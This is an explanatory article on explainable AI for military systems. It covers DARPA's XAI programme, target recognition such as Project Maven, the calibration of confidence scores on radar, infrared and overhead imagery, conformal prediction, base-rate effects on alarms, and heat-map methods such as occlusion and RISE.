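# Explainable AI for military systems and its trade-off with performance

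## What military AI systems do and who needs them explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. Armed forces use software that learns from examples to find vehicles in images, sort intelligence, fly uncrewed aircraft and draft plans for commanders, and the people who act on its outputs usually cannot follow how it reached them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a large programme on this problem from 2017 to 2021. It started by assuming that accurate models tend to be hard to explain, so a military buyer might have to give up some accuracy to get a clearer explanation, or the reverse.

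### Four military uses

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and identifies military objects in sensor data. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Its imagery work now belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven detects and identifies objects in still images and video and passes the detections to other military systems. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early case, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers driving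 home, but the US military rejected his claim. An explanation of how the software recognised the vehicle would not have shown whether the men inside were fighters.

Intelligence agencies also use machine learning to prioritise what analysts look at. Drones, satellites and intercepts yield far more material than analysts can examine, so the Pentagon turned to machine learning to make a first pass, as Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* recounts. An NGA system called ASPEN helps analysts monitor known sites for known behaviour and search elsewhere for activity nobody has catalogued. Ranking mistakes are harder to notice than a false alarm over a target, because analysts may never see an item that the software ranks low.

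Uncrewed vehicles raise a different problem because their output is behaviour. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes semi-autonomous flight tests of two designs, the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44, with autonomy software from two companies. A YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, and the U.S. Air Force stressed that humans kept oversight of weapon release. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October an F-22 pilot gave one of these aircraft high-level directives while airborne. By November the aircraft were flying in formation and using air combat tactics beyond visual range, according to Stassis's (2026) *First-ever Collaborative Combat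 Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. A pilot who gives only high-level directives leaves the detailed choices to the software, and may later want to know why it made them.

Decision support systems give a commander or analyst assessments or options and leave the decision to that person. In a 2025 experiment called DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators tried out tools that generate courses of action, or sequences of moves to carry out a commander's intent. According to the Air Force's initial results, reported in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard. The comparison somewhat favors the tools because it sets the best of several against typical human performance,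 and the simulation left out most weather effects. One participating officer called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

Such tools are already widely used. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence feeds for commanders and speeds up targeting, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, which leaves little time to study any one recommendation.

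### Why a trained network is a black box

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. For example, it might label a small radar image of a vehicle "tank" or "truck". Object detection is harder because the program must locate and name each object in a whole scene. It usually marks each object's location with a box. Most modern image classifiers and detectors are neural networks.

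A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total on. In many networks it replaces a negative total with zero, so that for inputs x₁, x₂ and so on the unit computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

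where the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next; a "deep" network has many layers. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per category, and the highest score decides the answer.

The weights start out random, and the computer adjusts them automatically during training. It runs a labelled example through the network, measures how far the answer was from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then measures accuracy on test images not used in training.

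*SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, by Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes six networks trained at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, to tell apart ten classes of military ground vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images. This kind of radar builds an image from echoes gathered along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. The networks were trained on computer simulations and tested on real radar measurements. The smallest had 352,666 parameters (weights and constants) and identified 91.15% of the test images correctly. The largest had about 134 million and identified 93.82%. The largest network was therefore 380 times the size of the smallest but less than three percentage points more accurate, though even the smallest has far too many parameters for anyone to read.

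Researchers call these networks black boxes because a person can see the input and the output but cannot follow how the network gets from one to the other. A developer can print every weight and check every multiplication, but no single weight represents a gun barrel or a set of tracks. The network's ability to tell a tank from a truck depends on thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually.

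Older AI systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps. But they were expensive to build and often failed outside the laboratory, so machine learning displaced them. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that even these traces left users dissatisfied, because a summary of a program's inner workings is often not the explanation a user needs.

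Militaries worry that a black-box network can score well for a bad reason. Suppose every training picture of one type of tank came from the same test range. A network could then identify that tank by the texture of the ground, pass a test that used pictures from the same range, and fail anywhere else. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift, and in war the enemy has a strong incentive to cause one. An accuracy figure alone cannot show whether a network relies on features of the vehicle or on something unimportant in the image, so Bauer and colleagues recommend using explanation methods to check.

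### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015, and research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, seeking machine-learning techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because a user who trusts a faulty system more after hearing its explanation is worse off.

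DARPA's explainable AI program started in May 2017 with eleven developer teams, each required to build both a model and an interface to explain it. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders, expected each team to cost roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. Five teams worked on data analysis, where software flags events in video and other media for an intelligence analyst. Three worked on autonomy, where software learns by trial and error to carry out missions with simulated vehicles, and three worked on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. DARPA planned for developers to spend 18 months demonstrating their systems on problems they chose themselves, followed by 30 months of evaluations. It insisted from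 the start on experiments with human users.

DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Only the first of these abilities is explanation in the everyday sense. A good record of the conditions in which a system fails would do much to provide the other two without anyone looking inside the model. Gunning expressed the same aims as questions a user might ask, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

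The agency proposed three strategies for getting there:

- **Deep explanation** keeps the deep network but changes its design or training, so that its internal features correspond to things people can name, or so that it produces an explanation along with its answer. One early idea was to train a second network, of the kind that writes captions for photographs, to write reasons for the first network's outputs.
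- **Interpretable models** replace the deep network with a method whose structure a person can read. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules, with probabilities attached, that a computer learns from data.
- **Model induction** leaves the original model alone and experiments on it. The researcher alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the pattern. For a picture of a tank, this could mean masking the turret, the tracks and the background in various combinations to see which changes lower the score for "tank".

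DARPA funded all three because it expected that no single method would be best. It thought interpretable models were worth pursuing even if they performed less well. This was consistent with a chart, marked "notional", that showed the most accurate methods as the least explainable.

### Explaining a model and building a readable one

Model induction yields a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output made after training, without changing the model. An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow the steps by which it reaches an output. If that model is a rule list, a rule may be bad, but the reader sees the rule that produced the answer. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it may misdescribe how the model identified a tank even when the identification is correct. Researchers use "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation reflects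 what the model relied on. DARPA's call was not strict about faithfulness. It suggested that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, although such explanations can be false.

DARPA's category of deep explanation overlaps with both interpretable models and post-hoc explanation. Redesigning a network around features that people can name makes it somewhat more interpretable, but using a network that writes captions to explain another network's finished answers is a post-hoc method.

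Researchers use "explainable" and "interpretable" differently, and sometimes as synonyms, so a claim that a military system is "interpretable" means little unless the speaker says which sense is meant. Bauer and colleagues at Sandia compare two influential definitions and add their own. For Arrieta and co-authors, a model is explainable if someone can develop methods to understand its decisions better, and interpretable if a human observer can understand the calculation itself. Cynthia Rudin reserves "explainability" for the use of a second, simpler model to account for a black box, and doubts that such accounts accurately describe how the black box works. Bauer and colleagues use "explainability" for extracting low-level facts about what influenced an output, such as which pixels mattered, and "interpretability" for turning those facts into terms a person can use, such as whether the pixels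 lay on the vehicle. By their definition, a researcher can do interpretability work on a network that Rudin would call uninterpretable.

### Who wants an explanation

Developers want to find faults before anyone relies on the system. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes a current project to help them do this, with funding from the Air Force's AI partnership with MIT. Its researchers are developing ways to detect when a model fails and to find accidental patterns in its training data. They are also helping to build an open-source toolbox that developers can use to debug predictions. Their case studies are synthetic weather radar maps for flight planning, signs of disease in medical images, and assessments of cyber vulnerabilities. The laboratory writes that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

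A tester has to judge whether good results will hold in untested conditions. NGA has begun a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models for robustness and reliability. An explanation could help an assessor by showing that a model depends on something likely to change, such as the background. DARPA described a similar user, the test operator of a new autonomous system, who must understand the system's decisions well enough to choose how to use it on later missions.

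DARPA's programme was mainly for operators, the service members and analysts who act on a system's output. An analyst whose software flags two trucks as loading cargo must decide whether to report the activity, pursue it or dismiss it as a false alarm. She needs the evidence for that output in a form she can check against the video. A diagram of the network might interest the developer, but it would not help her decide.

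Commanders often receive a finished product and are removed from the data behind it. A commander choosing between machine-generated courses of action would want to know which considerations, such as fuel, risk or timing, drove the ranking and what assumptions the software used. NGA marks products that no human has touched as "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and states which steps a machine performed, but the label does not explain the result. According to Breaking Defense, NGA's director said in 2025 that this labeling lets commanders assess the product and ask further questions.

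After a mission, a reviewer asks why the system behaved as it did. In DARPA's autonomy scenario, the software explains its behaviour in an after-action review, and the operator then decides which tasks to delegate to it next time. A reviewer has hours, while an operator may have only seconds, so the reviewer can use longer and more technical explanations if someone kept the sensor data and the exact version of the model. When the review concerns a death, people outside the armed forces also want an explanation. The Pentagon opened a second review of the 2019 strike in Syria after the American broadcaster NPR investigated it, but Shabibi notes that the Pentagon never released the results.

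## Confidence scores and how far they can be believed

Most recognition software attaches a confidence score to each output, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how sure the operator should be. A score explains very little because it gives no reasons for the output. But it takes almost no effort to produce, an operator can read it in a second, and it is relevant to DARPA's question of when a user can trust the system. A language model's output can also include a statement of confidence in words, but the scores described here come directly from a network's calculations.

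### From raw outputs to a score

Engineers use the word "logits" for the raw outputs of a classifier's last layer, one per category. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With K categories and logits z₁ to z_K, the score for category k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a radar image of a vehicle produces logits of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "launcher". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by the total gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the operator's screen shows "tank, 0.84".

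Nothing in the formula ties a score of 0.84 to how often the network is right, although the scores look like probabilities. An engineer can change the scores without changing the network's answer, usually by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T, the "temperature", before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the scores become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so "tank" still comes first. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits, so the network gives the same answer to every image and its accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. An armed force can therefore try to correct a network's scores this way without losing any accuracy.

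To choose the temperature T, the engineer sets aside labelled images that the network did not train on, called a calibration set, and picks the value that gives the true labels the highest probability overall. A few hundred images can be enough because T is the only number to fit. A temperature above 1 lowers the top score, and one below 1 raises it. The method goes wrong if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that the fit then keeps improving as T approaches zero, which pushes every top score towards 1. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple precaution.

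### Calibration and how to measure it

A network is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability that a prediction with a score of p is correct should equal p, for every value of p.

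No test set has enough images to check every possible score, so researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a system makes 1,000 detections:

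| Average score | Detections | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 55% | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The last column adds up to 0.06, so the scores are off by six percentage points on average. Every error here comes from scores that are too high, which researchers call overconfidence.

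An average like this can hide larger gaps in individual bins. The largest gap here is 0.09, in the top bin, which contains the detections an operator has most reason to act on. A low ECE also does not make a system useful. If half the vehicles in an area are tanks, a program that labels every vehicle "tank, 0.5" is perfectly calibrated but gives the operator no new information.

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was right more often, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They traced this partly to training, though they did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training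 error further only by raising its confidence scores, so the scores keep rising. Temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy they tested, but they assumed that the calibration and test images came from the same source, which military users often cannot assume.

### When the box can be wrong too

An object detector gives a label, a score and a box around the object, and the box can be wrong even when the label is right. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger et al., 2020) counts a detection as correct if the label matches and the box overlaps the true box by more than a set amount. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. Of 100 detections with a score of 0.9, 90 should pass both tests.

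This definition replaces accuracy with precision, the share of detections that are correct. An object that the detector missed has no score and is left out of the calculation, so a detector could miss half the launchers in an area and still be perfectly calibrated. Küppers and colleagues also found that one detector's calibration error depended heavily on the object's position in the image and rose towards the edges, which a single figure for the whole image would not show.

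The overlap threshold can reject slightly misplaced detections of very small targets, which are common in drone images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) gives the example of a box 32 pixels wide and 96 high. If the detector places it two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too high, the IoU is still about 0.87. The same error on a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high gives 0.30, which counts as a miss. The paper studies detections of people in HIT-UAV, a public set of infrared drone images taken from 60 to 130 metres up, with civilian search and rescue and surveillance in mind. Of the detections that fell below 0.5 and had no other person nearby, 83.8% were correct by a measure based on distance instead of overlap.

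The choice of measure also affected training. Zhang and Su give partial credit for an imperfect box instead of marking it right or wrong, and by this measure the detector's calibration error was between 0.065 and 0.069, depending on how strongly people stood out from the background. The error rose to between 0.068 and 0.076 when they added a training penalty that was meant to improve calibration and used IoU to test correctness. Using the distance measure in the penalty gave better results than using IoU, and detection accuracy barely changed. Some of that gain was measured with their own measure, but a separate check on how far each box's centre was from the target supported it.

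A calibration figure is only as reliable as the labels that define which answers were correct. *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI*, by Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, reports that temperature scaling cut the calibration error of a civilian search-and-rescue system from 0.93 to 0.14. ("SAR" here means search and rescue, not radar.) But the researchers generated the "correct" labels from file names. In their synthetic videos, for example, a frame counted as positive if its number was divisible by three. The improvement therefore does not show whether the system found victims, and a buyer who saw only the two figures could not know that.

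### Scores on radar, infrared and overhead images

Much of the published work on recognising military vehicles by radar uses MSTAR, a DARPA dataset more than two decades old. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, trained three networks on it and tested them on images taken from different angles. The calibration errors were 0.011, 0.034 and 0.183. All three networks learned the same ten vehicle types, so the choice of network alone made a large difference to calibration.

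The network with the worst result was almost perfect on its training and validation images, but its accuracy on the test images fell from 93% to 76% in the last pass of training. A developer in the field would not have the test labels and would have seen only the near-perfect figures. The best network had a tiny average gap between confidence and accuracy, but the gap was 0.66 in its worst bin, though that bin probably held few images.

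Temperature scaling did not fix the calibration of any of the networks. The best network made no errors on the validation set, so the fitting procedure chose a temperature of 0.03. This multiplied every logit by about 32 and doubled the network's calibration error. Mattei and Loureiro describe the same failure, which occurred here on images of military vehicles.

MSTAR is also an easy test. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan (2026) argues that networks often exceed 95% accuracy on it because each image contains a single, centred target with little clutter. In early experiments on a newer radar dataset, moving the target off centre or rotating it reduced performance substantially. Calibration errors measured on MSTAR are therefore probably close to the lowest a system will achieve.

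In infrared images, a detector's confidence score can depend on the background as well as the target. Zhang and Su cut people out of scenes where they stood out weakly from the background and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, into scenes with stronger contrast. The detector's scores rose by 0.15 on average, after allowing for the effect of pasting itself. Pasting in the other direction lowered them by 0.11. Both shifts were statistically significant, though the samples were small (44 and 36 cases).

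Better data can also make confidence scores less reliable. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a pedestrian detector the true temperature difference between each person and the surroundings. It found people slightly more accurately than a version that used an imitation based on grey levels. But its calibration error was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when they mismatched the temperatures and the people or removed the absolute temperature scale. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method unrelated to heat, removed only part of the difference. Detection improved further when random values replaced the real temperatures.

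The clearest evidence on distribution shift comes from civilian satellite and aerial images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 existing image networks, about half of which had learned from satellite or aerial imagery and most of the rest from ordinary photographs. The researchers froze each network, trained a small final layer to classify scenes, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clean images, the networks were right about 84% of the time, and the average calibration error was below 0.04 in both groups. At the middle of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%. That drop is expected when cloud hides the scene, but a useful confidence score would have fallen with it. Instead, the calibration error rose to 0.40 for the networks that had learned from overhead imagery and 0.24 for the others, nearly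 always because the networks were overconfident.

Ranking the 16 networks by calibration on clean images gave almost no information about their ranking under cloud, so clean tests did not help in choosing a network for bad conditions. Sensor noise did even more damage than cloud, and motion blur did less.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the overhead-imagery networks may have done worse because their internal features changed less when cloud covered the scene. The final layer would then have received similar input and produced nearly the same confidence, even though the information needed for the right answer was gone. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, partly because one network with similarly stable features was the least overconfident. The clouds were simulated, and full retraining might change the result.

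Temperature scaling made almost no difference under cloud, and it had a mixed record on radar:

| Test | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, standard network (Lee and Kim) | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Radar, ResNet-18 (Lee and Kim) | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Radar, all-convolutional network (Lee and Kim) | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| Simulated cloud, overhead-imagery networks (Lehmann and colleagues) | 0.400 | 0.403 |
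| Simulated cloud, general networks (Lehmann and colleagues) | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The failure under cloud happened because the engineers fitted T on clean images, and that single value stays fixed when the weather changes. They could refit it on images from the new conditions, but someone would have to label those images first. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors that move between settings, calls recalibration without such labels difficult and notes that the errors can differ by class, object size and region. In a war, engineers would most need labels for equipment that an enemy has just repainted or modified.

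Adding radar to optical images helps software see through cloud, but does not automatically correct its confidence scores. In *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which combines the two, competing methods were still overconfident in the cloudy parts of the image, while the paper's own method stayed close to calibrated.

None of these figures comes from a fielded military system. Evidence is scarce even for civilian satellite models. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that introduced such models and found no calibration measurements.

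### Asking several networks

To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks separately, from different random starting weights, and average their scores. Suppose five networks give an image "tank" scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The average is 0.55, and the operator can tell from the disagreement that the image is hard to classify, which the first network's 0.95 alone would not have shown.

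An ensemble of five networks needs roughly five times the training and five times the computing for each image. That may be tolerable in a data centre but is a serious burden on a small drone. Engineers can avoid most of the extra computing by sharing one large network and training only several final layers, as Lehmann and colleagues did. Their ensembles reduced the calibration error somewhat under moderate cloud, but most of it remained. For one network, the ensemble reduced the error at the middle level of cloud and increased it at the highest. If all the members rely on the same features, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

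Ensembles can also reduce accuracy, unlike temperature scaling. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of three-dimensional detection for civilian driving, found that ensembles were poorly calibrated and less accurate than the ordinary detector. It found the same for Monte Carlo dropout, a less computationally demanding substitute that runs one network many times with random units switched off.

Another option is to fit a second statistical model, a Gaussian process, that estimates its own uncertainty. Lee and Kim used one to predict the error in each score from the features in the network's layers. It cut the error of their worst radar network from 0.183 to 0.085, which is still large but much lower than with temperature scaling. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, which roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

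### Answering with a set of labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers, and comes with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. It works with any trained network, however badly calibrated. For each image in a calibration set, the engineer calculates a measure of the network's error, such as 1 minus the score of the true label. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the engineer sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that value is 0.90, the system will list every label whose score is at least 0.10. For the vehicle with scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the answer becomes "tank or truck".

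With a 90% target, conformal prediction produces a list of labels that contains the true one at least 90% of the time, on average. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the lists are longer. The method adds little computation, since the engineer runs the network once over the calibration set and afterwards the system only compares scores with a threshold. The main drawback is that the answers are less specific. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), three versions of the method all reached a 90% target in the median trial, with longer lists than for an 80% target. At 80%, one version gave short lists, while the other two gave noticeably longer lists that contained the true label more often than required.

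The guarantee rests on an assumption that is hard to meet in military use. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a study in civil aviation, explains that the data must be exchangeable, meaning that the calibration images and the new image could appear in any order without changing the probabilities. The new image must therefore come from the same statistical population as the calibration images. A new season, a new sensor or new camouflage can break this assumption, and the list on the screen will look the same as before. Some versions of the method tolerate certain kinds of shift, but they need assumptions about how far the data can move.

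The guarantee is also an average over all objects. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a system could leave "launcher" off the list for every launcher and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, but then they need enough labelled examples of every class, including the rare ones. With detectors, the box needs a margin of error too. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), the simplest way to cover the label and the box together is to use the widest margin that any class requires, which keeps the guarantee but makes the margins far too large.

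A list can still be more useful than a single confident guess. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) gives a military example in which the software reports that an aircraft may be either a bomber or a civilian airliner until more evidence arrives. Instead of using conformal prediction, the software combines several classifiers and assigns belief directly to groups of similar classes, so the conformal guarantee does not apply. But the practical benefit is similar. An air defence officer who reads "bomber or airliner" has a clear reason to wait, but might take "bomber, 0.55" as weak confirmation that the aircraft is a bomber.

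### Inputs unlike anything in training

Softmax divides a total of 1 among the categories on its list, so it cannot indicate that an object belongs to none of them. A network trained to recognise ten types of vehicle will assign one of those ten names to an eleventh type, or to a barn. Softmax also discards information that might have warned the operator. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 produce a top score of 0.84, and so do logits of −6, −8 and −9, because softmax uses only the differences between them. The second set indicates little support for any category, but the operator would see the same score.

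Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs check the largest logit before softmax. Others use the network's internal features. One common approach records the average features for each class during training and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system flags the image instead of classifying it. This adds little computation because the network has already produced the features. Comparing each new image with its nearest neighbours in the training set takes more memory and time.

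Choosing the threshold is harder. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that the right value for radar targets varies with the number and type of unknown vehicles, and that a fixed threshold becomes less effective at filtering them out as more new types appear. An armed force would have to set the threshold before knowing which vehicles the enemy will use.

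The kind of unfamiliar input used in a test also matters. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tests radar networks on several kinds, from random noise and photographs of everyday objects to known military vehicles seen from a much steeper angle, which shortens their shadows. Noise looks nothing like a vehicle, so rejecting it proves little. The steep-angle images are a more realistic test, but the right response to them is less obvious. Flagging a known tank because it appears at a new angle may throw away a correct identification and give an analyst another image to examine, while accepting it means relying on a score that nobody has checked under those conditions.

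A system could pass its low-scoring images to a person. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by withholding the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. The remaining answers were more accurate on clean images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as cloud or noise increased, because many of the wrong answers had high scores. The researchers suggest looking for warning signs in the system's internal features instead, though they have not shown that this would produce better scores.

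### The chance that an alarm is genuine

Even a detector that works exactly as its test results promise can give an operator the wrong impression. Suppose it raises an alarm for 90% of missile launchers and for 5% of other vehicles, and that one vehicle in 100 in the area is a launcher. Among 10,000 vehicles there are 100 launchers, and the detector finds 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are launchers, or about 15%. The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

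P(launcher | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Most of the alarms are false because ordinary vehicles far outnumber launchers. The share of vehicles in the area that are launchers, called the base rate, has a large effect on how many alarms are correct. If one vehicle in 10 were a launcher, the same detector would be right in 67% of its alarms.

Calibration does not remove this problem, because a score is calibrated only for the mix of objects in the calibration set. Developers often test on sets with many examples of each target, because they could not measure much with only a few. If half the test vehicles were launchers, about 95% of the alarms would be genuine, and a well-calibrated system would give them scores averaging about 0.95. In an area where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, 15% of alarms with those same scores would be genuine. This change in the mix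 is a distribution shift, even if every image looks just like the ones in the test.

An engineer who knows the new base rate can correct for this. The alarms in the balanced test have odds of 18 to 1 of being genuine. Multiplying by the odds that any vehicle in the area is a launcher, 1 to 99, gives odds of 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15%. But the base rate has to come from outside the image, usually from an intelligence estimate, which may be badly wrong. Without the correction, the operator has to adjust the score mentally, and only experiments with people can show how operators actually react to a score.

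Reducing false alarms helps more than finding more launchers. If the detector caught every launcher but still raised false alarms on 5% of other vehicles, only 17% of its alarms would be genuine. If it still caught 90% of launchers but its false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, 65% would be genuine. Pairing the original detector with a second sensor that has the same error rates would raise the share to about 77%, counting only vehicles that set off both. This assumes the two sensors make mistakes independently, but a good decoy might fool both.

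## How heat maps show what a model relied on

A heat map is an overlay that colours the parts of an image by how much they influenced the model's output, usually from blue for little influence to red for a lot. Researchers also call these overlays saliency maps or attribution maps. A confidence score may lead an operator to doubt an alarm, but only the heat map shows which part of the image set it off. Red on a turret gives the label "tank" some visible support, while red on the road beside the vehicle gives the operator a reason to look again.

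Most heat maps are post-hoc explanations, so making them does not affect the model's accuracy. Each map explains one output for one image and may not hold for the next image. Some of the methods below hide parts of the image, some calculate how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels, and some fit a simpler model to the black box. All of them produce plausible pictures, but these may not be faithful to the model.

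### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. The engineer runs the model on the original image, covers one patch with a plain colour, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. After doing this for every patch, the engineer colours each patch on the heat map according to its drop in score.

Suppose the software labels a picture "tank" with a score of 0.84, and the engineer cuts the picture into four cells:

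| Covered cell | What it contains | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Trees | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Top right | Turret and gun | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Bottom left | Tracks | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Bottom right | Bare ground | 0.87 | −0.03 |

The turret cell is red and the tracks are somewhat paler. Covering the ground raised the score slightly, so the ground counted a little against "tank". This took only five runs of the model, but four cells are too coarse to separate the gun from the turret. Smaller patches give finer maps but need more runs. Bauer and colleagues used a method closely related to occlusion and cut 128-by-128-pixel radar images into 3-by-3-pixel blocks, which means roughly 1,800 runs per image.

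Covering one patch at a time can also miss something important. If a network can recognise a tank from either the turret or the tracks, covering one of them barely changes the score, and the map shows neither. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dealt with this by covering random combinations of regions. Their method makes many random masks, multiplies the image by each mask so that the hidden parts go dark, and records the score each time. The importance of a pixel λ is then

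S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)

where N is the number of masks, f(I ⊙ M_i) is the model's score for the image under mask i, M_i(λ) is 1 if that mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and E[M] is the share of masks that leave a pixel visible. The formula looks worse than it is. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, it is essentially the average score over the masked images in which that pixel was visible.

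There are six ways to leave two of the four cells in the tank picture visible. Suppose they give these scores:

| Visible cells | Score |
|---|---|
| Turret and tracks | 0.80 |
| Turret and trees | 0.60 |
| Turret and ground | 0.50 |
| Tracks and trees | 0.30 |
| Tracks and ground | 0.30 |
| Trees and ground | 0.10 |

The turret was visible in the first three images, so its importance is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.63. The tracks get 0.47, the trees 0.33 and the ground 0.30. Most of the trees' 0.33 comes from the one image where the turret was also visible, so a region's score is meaningful mainly in comparison with the others. With too few masks, a patch of background can score high by chance because it was visible alongside the turret several times.

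In practice, the software makes each mask by drawing a small grid of random ones and zeros, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. Hiding individual pixels at random would need far more samples, and the speckle could disturb the network's scores. In one demonstration in *RISE*, a network mistakenly detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep.

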